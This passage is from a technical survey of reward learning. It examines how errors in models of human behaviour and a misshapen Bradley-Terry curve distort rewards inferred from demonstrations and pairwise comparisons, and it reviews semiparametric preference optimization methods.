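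Keeping old comparisons slows the cycle, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. Drawing one response in each pair from a fixed reference policy, as greedy sampling does, also limits how far the mix of pairs can shift. But the other response comes from the changing policy, so the best-fitting reward can still move.

Dai and colleagues found the same kind of instability with observed rewards when playing an arm produces evidence against the model that recommends it. They also found that, under mild symmetry assumptions, the conditions for the posterior to keep fluctuating among all the candidates become harder to meet as the number of candidates grows. A posterior over many candidates should therefore usually settle on one or a few of them. Whether this also holds when the learner sees only comparisons is an open question.

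## Does a nearly right model of behaviour give a nearly right reward?

In the length example, the learner's model of the raters was badly wrong. Developers can usually make the model more accurate by including known human failings, such as short-sightedness. The model will still be slightly wrong, so they need to know whether a small error in it leads to only a small error in the reward.

Most of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the learner watches a person act, for example steering a robot arm, and infers the reward function that explains the actions. These records of behaviour are called demonstrations. The feedback model here is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which a person in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

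$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ e^{\beta Q^\star(s,a)}$$

$Q^\star(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward if the person takes $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$, which the IRL literature calls the temperature, sets how reliably the person takes the better action. With two actions and $\beta=1$, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry curve applied to $Q^\star$.

Two groups have studied small errors in models of human behaviour and drawn nearly opposite conclusions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) expect better models of people to give better rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. Their theorems are compatible, but they use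 different measures and assumptions.

### A tiny error that ruins the estimate

Hong and colleagues first show that a nearly right model of behaviour does not guarantee a nearly right reward. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and for every reward function, but whose data leads maximum likelihood to infer a badly wrong reward.

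In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. An unknown parameter $\theta$ sets which numbers give the highest reward, with low numbers best if $\theta$ is near 0 and high numbers best if it is near 1. For this person $\theta$ is near 0, but they are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny window just below 1. The learner sees one pick from that window and wrongly infers that $\theta$ is near 1. If the window is a trillionth wide, the person picks from it about once in 1,700 times, and the KL divergence from the model is only about 0.011.

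The general proof does the same for every action in the dataset. It raises the probability density in a tiny interval around each one, but only for the true reward function, and it makes the intervals narrow enough to keep the divergence below any chosen limit. (The printed theorem puts the squared error above half of its largest possible value. Only a quarter is guaranteed, because the learner's estimate may lie in the middle of the range.)

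The observed actions are the person's most likely ones in that they have the highest density. But the person would almost never produce a whole dataset of them, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice. The construction fits the model to the data after the fact, as in the brittleness theorem of Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan.

### When small errors stay small

Their positive result needs the assumed model to be strongly log-concave. This means that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters $\theta$, curves downward with curvature at least $c$ in every direction. The likelihood then has a single peak, and it falls away from that peak at a guaranteed rate. If $\theta^\star$ is the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the learner's estimate, $\pi^\star$ the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, the bound is

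$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^\star\|^2\ \le\ \frac2c\ \mathbb E_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^\star(\cdot\mid s;\theta^\star)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^\star)\big)\Big]$$

The average on the right runs over the states the person visits, so the model may be wrong about states the person never reaches. The squared error is proportional to the divergence, so dividing the divergence by 100 divides the guaranteed error by 10.

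To prove the bound with unlimited data, let $D(\theta)$ be the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model's prediction at $\theta$. Maximum likelihood picks the $\tilde\theta$ that minimises $D$. Because the loss has curvature at least $c$, moving from its minimum to $\theta^\star$ raises the loss by at least $\frac c2\|\tilde\theta-\theta^\star\|^2$. The rise is $D(\theta^\star)-D(\tilde\theta)$, which can't exceed $D(\theta^\star)$ because a divergence is never negative. Rearranging gives the bound.

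The longer printed proof drops one term as if it were a KL divergence, but its actions are drawn from the wrong distribution, so the term could have either sign. The shorter argument avoids this problem when data are unlimited. It also requires log-concavity only for the assumed model, whereas Hong and colleagues require it for the real person too.

#### Where log-concavity fails

Planning can break the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move if $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. The value of going up is the value of the best plan that starts that way, and different plans are best at the two ends of the range. So when a learner observes the person going up, its likelihood has two peaks that are far apart. A tiny error in the model can change which peak is higher and move the estimate most of the way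 across the range.

Skalse and Abate object that log-concavity is hard to interpret and that nobody has established when to expect it. Hong and colleagues had already run experiments on natural biases, but these test the theorem's prediction that reward error stays small when the divergence is small, not whether log-concavity holds.

### The gridworld and Lunar Lander experiments

The simplest experiments use three grids of 8 by 4 squares. A distant goal is worth 3, a closer waypoint is worth 1, and lava squares trap the agent and give no reward. Moves go in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The learner is given everything except the value of the goal, which it estimates from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. It assumes a Boltzmann-style person who plans correctly.

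Hong and colleagues gave the simulated person one of two biases. An overconfident person underestimates the chance of slipping and heads for the goal too often, while a short-sighted person discounts the future too steeply and settles for the waypoint. They calculated exactly how often each simulated person visits each square, so there was no sampling noise. In all three grids, small divergences went with small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

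The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, which had 32 candidate values. Each dataset had 10,000 observations. The researchers simulated pilots who misjudged the thrusters and pilots who had not finished learning the game. Reward error again stayed small when the divergence was small.

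They then collected play from 10 people and trained a network to imitate it. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers treated the network as the real person and blended the learner's model from near-perfect piloting towards the network's behaviour. The reward error fell as the model improved, with no sudden jumps.

These results are encouraging, but the tests are easy. The model matches the imitated person exactly at the end of the blend, so the error has to disappear there. More importantly, each experiment has only one unknown number. The learner can't mistake a bias for an elaborate pattern of rewards across the environment, because its candidates include no such pattern.

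The experiments also matter more than the accompanying theory for these biases. Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^\star)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^\star|$$

when the person discounts at $\gamma^\star$ and the learner assumes $\tilde\gamma$. Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. In the gridworld, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount rates near 0.98, the learner would need to know the discount rate to within about 0.0000013 for this bound to guarantee a divergence below 0.1.

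### Judging a reward by how it orders policies

Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward parameters, which can be a poor guide to whether two rewards favour the same policies. Doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing any preference between policies. If two answers have rewards of 0.01 and 0, swapping those rewards hardly moves the parameters but reverses which answer is preferred.

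Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask whether the learned reward puts policies in the same order as the true one. They proved that two reward functions order all policies identically exactly when one can be turned into the other by a combination of three changes:

- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping pays some reward earlier and takes it back later, adjusted for discounting. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, for any function $\Phi$.
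- Redistribution changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps the action's expected reward the same.

Their definition of robustness uses two feedback models: $f$, which the learner assumes, and $g$, which the person really follows. With unlimited data from a person whose true reward is $R_2$, the learner settles on some $R_1$ for which $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$. The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if the two rewards in every such pair, without exception, order policies the same way. The definition also requires that the learner would find the right ordering if $f$ were true, that $f$ can reproduce whatever $g$ produces, and that $f$ and $g$ differ.

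| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ordering of all policies | Errors that preserve the best policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann | A wrong temperature | Any behaviour that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy (reward plus a bonus for randomness) | A wrong weight on the bonus | No simple description |
| Perfect optimality | None | None |

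The temperature result holds because assuming the wrong $\beta$ only rescales the reward. If the person's real $\beta$ is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learner doubles every $Q^\star$ to match the choices, which amounts to doubling every reward. The result still holds if the error in $\beta$ varies between reward functions, but not if it varies between states, because the learner would then scale some rewards more than others.

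The results in the right-hand column allow larger errors in the model. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model finds the best policies even if the real choice probabilities follow a completely different curve, as long as the best action is always the most likely one. This requires the learner's candidates to include every reward function, so that it can match any behaviour exactly.

#### A distance between orderings

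Exact agreement is a demanding test, and in 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount rate would give only a slightly wrong ordering. To check, Skalse and Abate used the STARC distance, which Skalse and other colleagues had introduced. To compute it, take all the versions of a reward function that differ only by shaping and redistribution, and pick the one with the smallest length as a vector. Rescale that version to length 1 and call it $s(R)$. Then

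$$d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac12\,\|s(R_1)-s(R_2)\|$$

The distance is 0 if the two rewards order policies identically and 1 if they order them in reverse. Up to constants, the worst-case regret relative to the range of possible rewards is small if and only if the distance is small.

If the two standardised vectors form an angle $\alpha$, the distance is $\sin(\alpha/2)$. By Skalse and Abate's definition, a distance of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an angle of 60°, although they describe it as nearly orthogonal. Unrelated rewards form an angle of 90° and are about 0.71 apart. A reward that treats all policies as equally good is a special case, with a distance of 0.5 from every reward that doesn't.

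### Why small changes in behaviour can reverse the reward

Skalse and Abate proved that, for any error limit below the maximum of 1, no continuous feedback model is robust to all small changes in behaviour under this distance. If a reward function $R$ ranks some policies above others, then $\kappa R$ and $-\kappa R$ rank them in opposite orders for any positive $\kappa$. But when $\kappa$ is tiny, a person with either reward acts almost at random. A real person who behaves very slightly differently from the model could therefore produce the data that the model predicts for someone with exactly opposite preferences.

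Someone with such weak preferences loses little in absolute terms when the learner gets them backwards, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge that the proof shows a problem only for rewards close to zero. Requiring rewards to have a fixed length doesn't solve it, because a large shaping term can bring a tiny reward up to that length without affecting behaviour.

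Suppose, however, that the learner knows lower and upper limits on the size of the reward after removing shaping and redistribution. Under the Boltzmann model, a standard compactness argument then shows that rewards within those limits that are a given STARC distance apart must produce behaviours at least some minimum distance apart. The learner can no longer mistake one of these rewards for another if the error in the model is small enough, and how small depends on the environment.

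### A slightly wrong discount rate

The discounting result doesn't depend on weak preferences. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a person can travel from a start to a finish directly or through a stop in between. The numbers here are illustrative. With a discount rate of 0.90, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much.

| Reward function | Direct route | First leg of detour | Second leg of detour | Value of detour at 0.90 | Value of detour at 0.89 |
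| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped | 1 | 180 | −200 | 0 | 2 |

For a person with a discount rate of 0.90, the later loss of 200 counts as 180 and exactly cancels the earlier gain. They therefore behave the same way under both reward functions, taking the direct route 73% of the time if $\beta=1$.

Suppose the shaped reward is the true one, but the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.89. In the data it learns from, the direct route is ahead by 1, which the plain reward explains perfectly. If the learner settles on the plain reward, it will rank the direct route ahead by 1, even though the detour is ahead by 1 under the true reward at a discount rate of 0.89.

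Making the discount error ten times smaller doesn't prevent the problem, because rewards of 1,800 and −2,000 produce the same reversal with a discount of 0.899. Skalse and Abate generalise this result to every environment in which actions affect what happens next, and to every feedback model that shaping leaves unchanged, including all three in the table of models. They show that however small the discount error is, the STARC distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

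The proof implies a slightly stronger result. If someone judges the rewards at a discount rate other than the person's, there is a reward function under which the person behaves the same way as under its exact opposite. The reward the learner infers is then at least 90° from one of the two, unless it infers that all policies are equally good. If someone judges the rewards at the person's own rate, the learner's model predicts the same behaviour for some reward and its opposite, and the outcome depends on how the learner breaks ties.

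The example depends on extreme rewards. If no reward exceeded 10 in size, a discount error of 0.01 would make the learner misjudge the detour by at most 0.1. But the pattern of a pleasure now and a nearly equal loss later is familiar from smoking and borrowing, and a larger discount error can cause a reversal without extreme rewards. If the person discounts at 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.80, rewards of 18 and −20 are enough. Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of how people discount vary fairly widely, so errors of this size are plausible.

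The harm also depends on how developers use the reward. Under the Boltzmann model, the learner reproduces the person's $Q^\star$ up to a constant in each state, even with the wrong discount rate. If developers optimise the learned reward in the same environment with the same wrong rate, they get the policy that is best by the person's own discounting, which in the example is the direct route. Problems arise when they correct the discount rate, or when they regard the person's short-sightedness as a mistake and want a policy that avoids it. Developers learn a reward instead of just copying behaviour mainly so that they can use it under new conditions.

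#### The same problem with dynamics

The feedback model also includes a person's beliefs about what their actions do. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid whose edges wrap around. On a slippery floor, a step to the right lands right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way.

Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. A second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. On the slippery floor, a step to the right has an expected reward of 1 under both functions, a step to the left −1, and a step up or down 0. On a dry floor, the first function favours stepping right and the second favours stepping left.

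Someone who expects to slip behaves the same way under both. A learner that thinks this person expects a dry floor can therefore infer the opposite of what they want. As with discounting, Skalse and Abate show that however small the error in the dynamics is, the STARC distance can still be 0.5 or more.

### Why both sets of theorems can be true

Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward function. In the detour example, raising the first leg's reward by 0.89 and lowering the second's by 1 doesn't change the learner's loss, so the loss has no curvature in that direction and $c=0$. Their bound of $2/c$ times the divergence is then infinite, so it doesn't rule out the reversal. In their gridworld, the learner could adjust only the value of the goal, and the loss was not flat in that direction.

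Skalse and Abate note an exception to their own negative results. If the learner knows that only a single transition carries any reward, a wrong discount rate does not change which policy is best. Restricting the candidate rewards can therefore remove the ambiguity, but if the restriction is false, the candidates will not include the true reward.

The choice of distance explains the disagreement about tiny rewards. When $\kappa$ is tiny, $\kappa R$ and $-\kappa R$ are close in parameter distance, but they are as far apart as possible in STARC distance because they order policies in opposite ways. The parameter distance is suitable when the unit of reward is meaningful and small losses are acceptable. The STARC distance is better if someone will optimise the learned reward without regard to its size.

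The remaining difference is that Hong and colleagues average over the data that one person with one true reward would produce, while Skalse and Abate want a worst-case guarantee that covers every reward function the person might have. Skalse and Abate also describe a compromise that requires robustness only within a set of likely rewards. If the set contains the true reward with probability 95%, and the learner always picks from it when it can, the guarantee holds with probability 95%. Nobody has shown what such a set looks like for real people, so how often the bad cases occur is an empirical question, and the Lunar Lander data provide little evidence on it.

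### From demonstrations to comparisons

The stability bound carries over well to the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF. With a linear reward, the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is concave, and there is no planning step that could create a second peak. A single comparison gives no information about features that don't differ between the two answers, but the proof only needs the loss to curve when averaged over comparisons. The constant $c$ is then at least the smallest slope of the logistic curve times the smallest eigenvalue of the coverage matrix $\Sigma$. Poor coverage therefore weakens this guarantee just as it weakened Zhu and colleagues' bound.

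For example, suppose raters give long answers a bonus of 0.1 instead of 1.5, and the short answer's true lead is 1. People then choose the short answer 71% of the time instead of 73%, and the KL divergence is about 0.001. If the learner knows that the lead is between −2 and 2, the bound limits its error to 0.14, compared with an actual error of 0.1. If the lead could be anywhere between −5 and 5, the bound rises to 0.55, because the curve is flat at the ends. For a neural reward model, the likelihood is not concave in the network's weights, so the theorem covers the fitted scores only if the network can assign scores freely and training finds the best fit.

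The construction with the tiny windows does not carry over to comparisons. A comparison has only two outcomes, so a large change in behaviour would noticeably increase the divergence. A divergence of 0.011 allows the probability of choosing an answer to move by at most about 7 percentage points. Written demonstrations are more vulnerable to this problem, because there are so many possible texts that a person could be far more likely than the model predicts to write a few particular ones without much affecting the total divergence.

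A wrong temperature is nearly harmless for comparisons. If raters are twice as decisive as the model assumes, every fitted lead doubles and the ranking stays the same. But the KL-penalised policy changes. With a penalty of $\beta=1$, a true lead of 1 should multiply an answer's odds by 2.7, but the fitted lead of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. Doubling the penalty would correct this, and developers who tune the penalty by trial may do so without noticing. No single penalty can correct the error if raters are decisive about some prompts and hesitant about others.

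Discounting and dynamics don't matter when people compare finished answers and the reward model gives each answer a single score, but they can matter for agents that take many steps. If a rater discounts at 0.90 when comparing the direct route with the detour, the plain and shaped rewards predict the same choices. A learner that splits a run's reward into steps therefore faces the same ambiguity as before.

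If the error is in the dynamics, the answer depends on what the rater sees. Skalse and Abate extend their result to any data source that redistribution leaves unchanged. This covers comparisons of plans, if the rater judges each plan by its expected results, but not comparisons of finished runs. In a finished run, the rater sees whether the agent slipped, so the two reward functions in the slippery floor example predict different choices.

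Preference learning has a similar problem if the learner assumes, as the optimality model does, that people always choose the better answer. Such a learner could learn that people prefer A to B and B to C. But it couldn't determine whether a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and C is better than one that always gives B, because that depends on whether people's preference for A over B is stronger than their preference for B over C. The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of each preference from how often people choose the less preferred answer, so its estimates depend on the curve it assumes relates the two.

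## Does it matter if the Bradley-Terry curve has the wrong shape?

Suppose one person has one true reward function, and their chance of picking the better of two responses rises with the difference in reward. The learner's only mistake is to assume a logistic curve when the real link function has another shape. The fitted rewards then usually put responses in the right order but space them wrongly. The wrong spacing harms some uses of a reward model but not others.

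*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains that people judge each response with a random error and pick the one that seems better, so the shape of the curve depends on how the errors are distributed. Errors with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, give the logistic curve. Normally distributed errors give the normal curve, the basis of a model Louis Thurstone published in 1927. The logistic curve became the usual choice partly because it is easier to work with.

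### When the ranking survives

If the real curve rises everywhere and passes through 50% at a reward difference of zero, the better of two responses wins most of their comparisons. With only two responses, the fitted model therefore ranks them correctly. With more, a logistic model generally can't match every pair's win rate at once, so the fit trades off errors across pairs.

The best-fitting reward still ranks responses in the order of their true rewards if both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same policy. Munos and colleagues showed that, in this case, it ranks responses by their average win rate against that policy. A response with a higher true reward has a higher win rate against any given response, so its average is higher too.

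The order can fail when responses face different opponents. Suppose the real curve is the normal one, and people compare three pairs:

- P with R, where P is worth 3.0 more and wins 99.87% of the time
- Q with M, where Q is worth 1.6 more and wins 94.5%
- M with R, where M is worth 1.6 more and wins 94.5%

Q is the best, at 3.2 above R. The logistic fit puts P 6.61 above R, but Q only 2.85 + 2.85 = 5.70 above R, so it predicts that P would beat Q 71% of the time. People would actually pick Q over P 58% of the time. The logistic curve approaches 100% more slowly than the normal curve, so it exaggerates one large gap more than two smaller ones. The fit reproduces all three observed win rates exactly, so more comparisons of the same pairs wouldn't reveal the mistake.

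### The same ranking can favour different policies

*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the Bradley-Terry loss captures the strength of preferences as well as their order. A curve with the wrong shape can therefore change which policy looks best.

Suppose a user asks for a program. A is a complete solution, B is a partial one and C is a failed attempt. Against C, A wins 99.9% of comparisons and B wins 76%. One policy always gives B. Another tries for A, succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise produces C. With C's reward set to zero, the two curves give:

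| Assumed curve | A | B | 20% chance of A | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 3.09 | 0.71 | 0.62 | Always give B |
| Logistic | 6.91 | 1.15 | 1.38 | Try for A |

The logistic and normal curves both rank A above B and B above C. But if the normal curve is the real one, the logistic fit leads to the worse policy. A wrong temperature couldn't cause this, because it multiplies every reward by the same number. The mistake is limited here, since the curves lead to different policies only when the chance of getting A is between 17% and 23%, and the loss is at most 0.19 per prompt.

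Comparing A with B as well doesn't fix the problem. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the maximum likelihood rewards become 6.08 for A and 1.16 for B, so a gamble with a 20% chance of A is still worth more than B, at 1.22. Frauen and colleagues define a different Bradley-Terry score, which converts each pair's win rate into log-odds and fits the scores by least squares, with every pair counting equally. This gives 6.57 for A and 1.49 for B, so B correctly scores higher than the gamble. But the result depends on which responses are included. With four answers as poor as C instead of one, the gamble scores higher than B under this method too.

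#### Is the order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. This is true if a developer generates several answers to a prompt and shows the one with the highest score. It is also true if the policy can give the best answer to every prompt and is not penalized for doing so.

RLHF maximises average reward under a KL penalty, so its result also depends on the spacing between rewards. If A's true reward is 3.09 above C's and $\beta=1$, the best policy multiplies A's odds against C by 22. A policy optimised for the logistic fit multiplies them by 999. No single $\beta$ corrects the multipliers for both A and B, since raising it to 2.24 brings A's back to 22 but makes B's 1.67 instead of the correct 2.03.

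Sun and colleagues also prove that a reward model that agrees with nearly all of people's labels has nearly the right order. Their theorem requires agreement with more than 85% of labels. Noisy labels can make this impossible, because even the true order disagrees with wrong labels. In one of their examples, people label only about 70% of pairs correctly.

One alternative to the Bradley-Terry model is an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won, without seeing its opponent. Its score reflects the response's chance of beating a typical opponent. If all responses face the same mix of opponents, the scores rank them correctly whatever the curve's shape, as long as it rises, but the gaps between scores depend on that mix.

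### Strong preferences

The choice of curve matters most when preferences are nearly unanimous. If an option loses one of 1,000 comparisons instead of ten, its win rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the gap inferred by the logistic model rises from 4.6 to 6.9. Nine more wins starting from a 50% win rate would raise the gap by only 0.04. Under the normal curve, the gap rises from 2.33 to 3.09 between 99% and 99.9%, an increase of 33%, compared with 50% under the logistic model.

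Developers rarely have 1,000 comparisons of one pair. Sun and colleagues point out that each response in RLHF data typically appears in just one comparison, whereas Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models. The network has to estimate a 99.9% win rate from other, similar pairs, and the assumed curve then converts that estimate into a reward difference. Their convergence bound divides the error in a reward difference by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is close to the win rate. This divisor is about 250 times smaller at 99.9% than at 50%, so they recommend comparing responses with similar rewards.

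Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how such errors spread to pairs that nobody compared. For any link function $g$ in their class, gaps add up through a third response $k$:

$$p_{ij}=g\big(g^{-1}(p_{ik})+g^{-1}(p_{kj})\big)$$

In their example, the data show $i$ beating $k$ 99% of the time and $k$ beating $j$ 2% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that $i$ beats $j$ 67% of the time. Suppose two training runs learn 99.99% and 98.01% for the first pair, each about one percentage point from the data. Their predictions for $i$ against $j$ are 99.5% and 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the former, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

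A different curve wouldn't remove the problem. With the normal curve, the figures are 95% and 50%. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that every smooth, symmetric, strictly rising curve that runs from 0 to 1 can magnify an error by any factor if preferences are strong enough. Developers can accept this sensitivity or use a model that represents strong preferences as weaker than they are.

However, large magnification of errors requires unusual combinations of probabilities. If the two known probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, Xu and Kankanhalli's formula implies that the Bradley-Terry model would more than double a small error in one of them in about 7% of cases, and magnify it more than tenfold in only 0.3%.

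One experiment tested the effect by using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons, the rate at which the second beat the third was varied from 0% to 100%, and the data included no comparisons between the first and third. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the trained model's preference probabilities from near 0 to near 1. Some of these jumps occurred where the theory didn't predict them, so the experiment shows that the model is sensitive to small changes in the data but only partly supports the theory's explanation.

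Xu and Kankanhalli suggest asking people to rank three or more responses at a time. They show that the probability of a whole ranking is less often highly sensitive under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. However, the two models predict the same pairwise probabilities from the same scores, so an error in a score distorts a pairwise prediction equally under both. Rankings can still help by providing more data.

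### When people see no difference

Many pairs of responses are about equally good, but labelling forms often force a choice. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens if people then choose at random. They use a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model with a number $\theta\ge 1$ that sets how often people see a tie. If $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward, a forced choice favours the first response with probability

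$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\Delta-\log\theta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(\Delta+\log\theta)$$

This curve is flatter in the middle than the logistic curve, so the Bradley-Terry model underestimates the gaps. With $\theta=5$, people see a tie in two thirds of comparisons between equally good responses. The model then estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.58 and a true gap of 5 as 4.06. The error is never more than $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.96 for $\theta=5$, and it never reverses the order of a pair.

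These figures are exact for one pair at a time. Two successive gaps of 1 look like 0.58 each, but the total gap of 2 looks like 1.30 instead of 1.17, so no single set of rewards can reproduce all three gaps.

Liu and colleagues correct the gaps during training. With $\theta=5$, the correction raised the preference accuracy of a 160-million-parameter language model from 53.3% to 60.4%. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the correction beat one trained with plain DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama3-70b as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen2-72b-instruct.

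The theory doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, because the correction leaves the order of each pair unchanged. The value of $\theta$ is also doubtful. At $\theta=5$, people would see a tie in more than half of pairs with a gap of 1 or less. But when Liu and colleagues asked the two judges to label ties in a dataset of over 160,000 pairs, Llama found 847 and Qwen found 3,553. Liu and colleagues had no human-labelled data with ties to check $\theta$ against.

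### Learning a policy without assuming a curve

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, avoids choosing a curve at all. The goal is the policy with the highest average reward among those within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. That policy has the same form as under a KL penalty, with the KL limit determining $\beta$. For any candidate policy $\pi$, define an index for each comparison:

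$$t_\pi=\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}$$

As in DPO's derivation, the best policy's index equals the true difference in reward divided by $\beta$, so people's choices depend on the index through some rising curve. Economists call this a single-index model and have used it for decades to study choices. If the best policy is among the candidates, the learner can look for a policy whose index explains the choices through some rising curve. DPO does the same search but assumes the curve is logistic.

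The spacing between rewards can still be recovered with a flexible curve. Differences in reward must add up, so the curve can't compensate for every way of stretching the rewards. Suppose A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time. The two gaps are then equal under any curve, so the win rate of A against C gives the curve's height at twice that gap. Many such chains of comparisons determine the rewards up to their overall scale, which the KL limit then sets.

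This can take a lot of data. For the chain just described, the normal curve predicts that A beats C 92.1% of the time and the logistic curve predicts 90.9%. Distinguishing them would take about 2,000 comparisons of A with C, even if both 76% figures were known exactly.

#### Three learners

Kallus proposes three ways to carry out the search:

- Profiled SPO (PSPO) fits the best rising curve for each candidate policy and picks the policy with the highest likelihood.
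- Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) estimates the curve by smoothing people's choices against the index. Its design makes small errors in the estimated curve matter less.
- Ranking SPO (RSPO) never estimates the curve. It takes one comparison that the first response won and another that it lost, and checks that the index is higher for the win.

The theorems concern the error in the index up to scale and shifts for each prompt, which also bounds the error in the policy. For $n$ comparisons, the rates are:

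| Learner | Simple policy class | Richer policy class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PSPO | Error approaches zero, no known rate | Error approaches zero, no known rate |
| OSPO | $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ | $n^{-1/(2+p)}$ for $0<p<2$ |
| RSPO | $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ | $n^{-1/(2+2p)}$ for $0<p<1$ |

The number $p$ measures the richness of the class differently for each learner, so the exponents aren't directly comparable. Kallus gives one case where the learners can be compared, in which the guaranteed error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$ for OSPO and $n^{-1/12}$ for RSPO. Halving that error takes 16 times as many comparisons for OSPO and about 4,000 times as many for RSPO.

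#### What the method still assumes

Kallus's theorems assume that the best policy is among the candidates. If it isn't, each learner targets its own best approximation, and the theorems no longer bound the distance to the best policy. Kallus's approach drops DPO's assumption that the curve is known, but keeps the assumption that the candidates include the best policy, which Gopalan and colleagues showed can fail.

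All comparisons must also share one curve. If people are more decisive about some prompts than others, the index may no longer explain their choices. Kallus notes that if each comparison can have its own curve, with only the 50% point in common, the data generally show which response is better but not by how much.

The comparisons need to cover the reference policy's responses and include enough chains to fix the spacing. The bound on policy error also assumes that every response has a probability above some fixed minimum under the reference policy. A long answer from a language model can have an extremely small probability, and Kallus doesn't calculate how large the bound's constant becomes when it does.

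#### The two experiments

Kallus simulated choices among 10 actions and trained a small neural network on 1,000 comparisons, repeating this 1,000 times. The simulated person chose one action over another with probability $\tfrac12\sigma(4(u-s))+\tfrac12\sigma(4(u+s))$, where $u$ is the first action's reward minus the second's. At $s=0$ this curve is logistic, and the person picks the better action 88% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.5. At $s=1.5$, the person picks it only 51% of the time for a difference of 0.5, 75% for 1.5 and 94% for 2. This is the same family of curves as forced choices between ties, with $\theta=e^{4s}$.

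Kallus compared the methods' average rewards at a KL divergence of 0.2 from the reference policy. All of them did well at $s=0$, and OSPO did best throughout. As $s$ rose, DPO's reward fell, while PSPO's stayed roughly level. RSPO did well at small values of $s$ but also got worse at larger ones. Kallus trained a version of RSPO that replaces the ranking check with a logistic loss, so RSPO's convergence theorem doesn't apply to it.

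In the second experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, wrote two answers to each of 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Scores from a separate reward model served as the true reward, and Kallus simulated choices with the same kind of curve. DPO again got worse as the curve moved away from the logistic shape, and the new methods were affected less. This time RSPO was the most stable, while OSPO and PSPO were noisy.

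The language-model result is weak evidence. Kallus averaged four runs, each with 100 training steps of four comparisons, and tested the policies on 64 prompts from the same pool as the training data. He also mixed a 5% share of the logistic curve into the PSPO and OSPO estimates to keep training stable. Neither experiment used human choices, so they show that the methods can work with one family of wrong curves but don't measure how far people's choices depart from the logistic curve.

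### Learning the curve or measuring the spacing

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) applies a similar idea to a fixed list of players or responses. The method starts with the logistic curve and fits a rating for each player. It then alternates between fitting the best rising curve for those ratings and refitting the ratings for that curve. Kallus's PSPO uses the same curve-fitting step, but instead of a list of ratings it fits a policy that can respond to new prompts.

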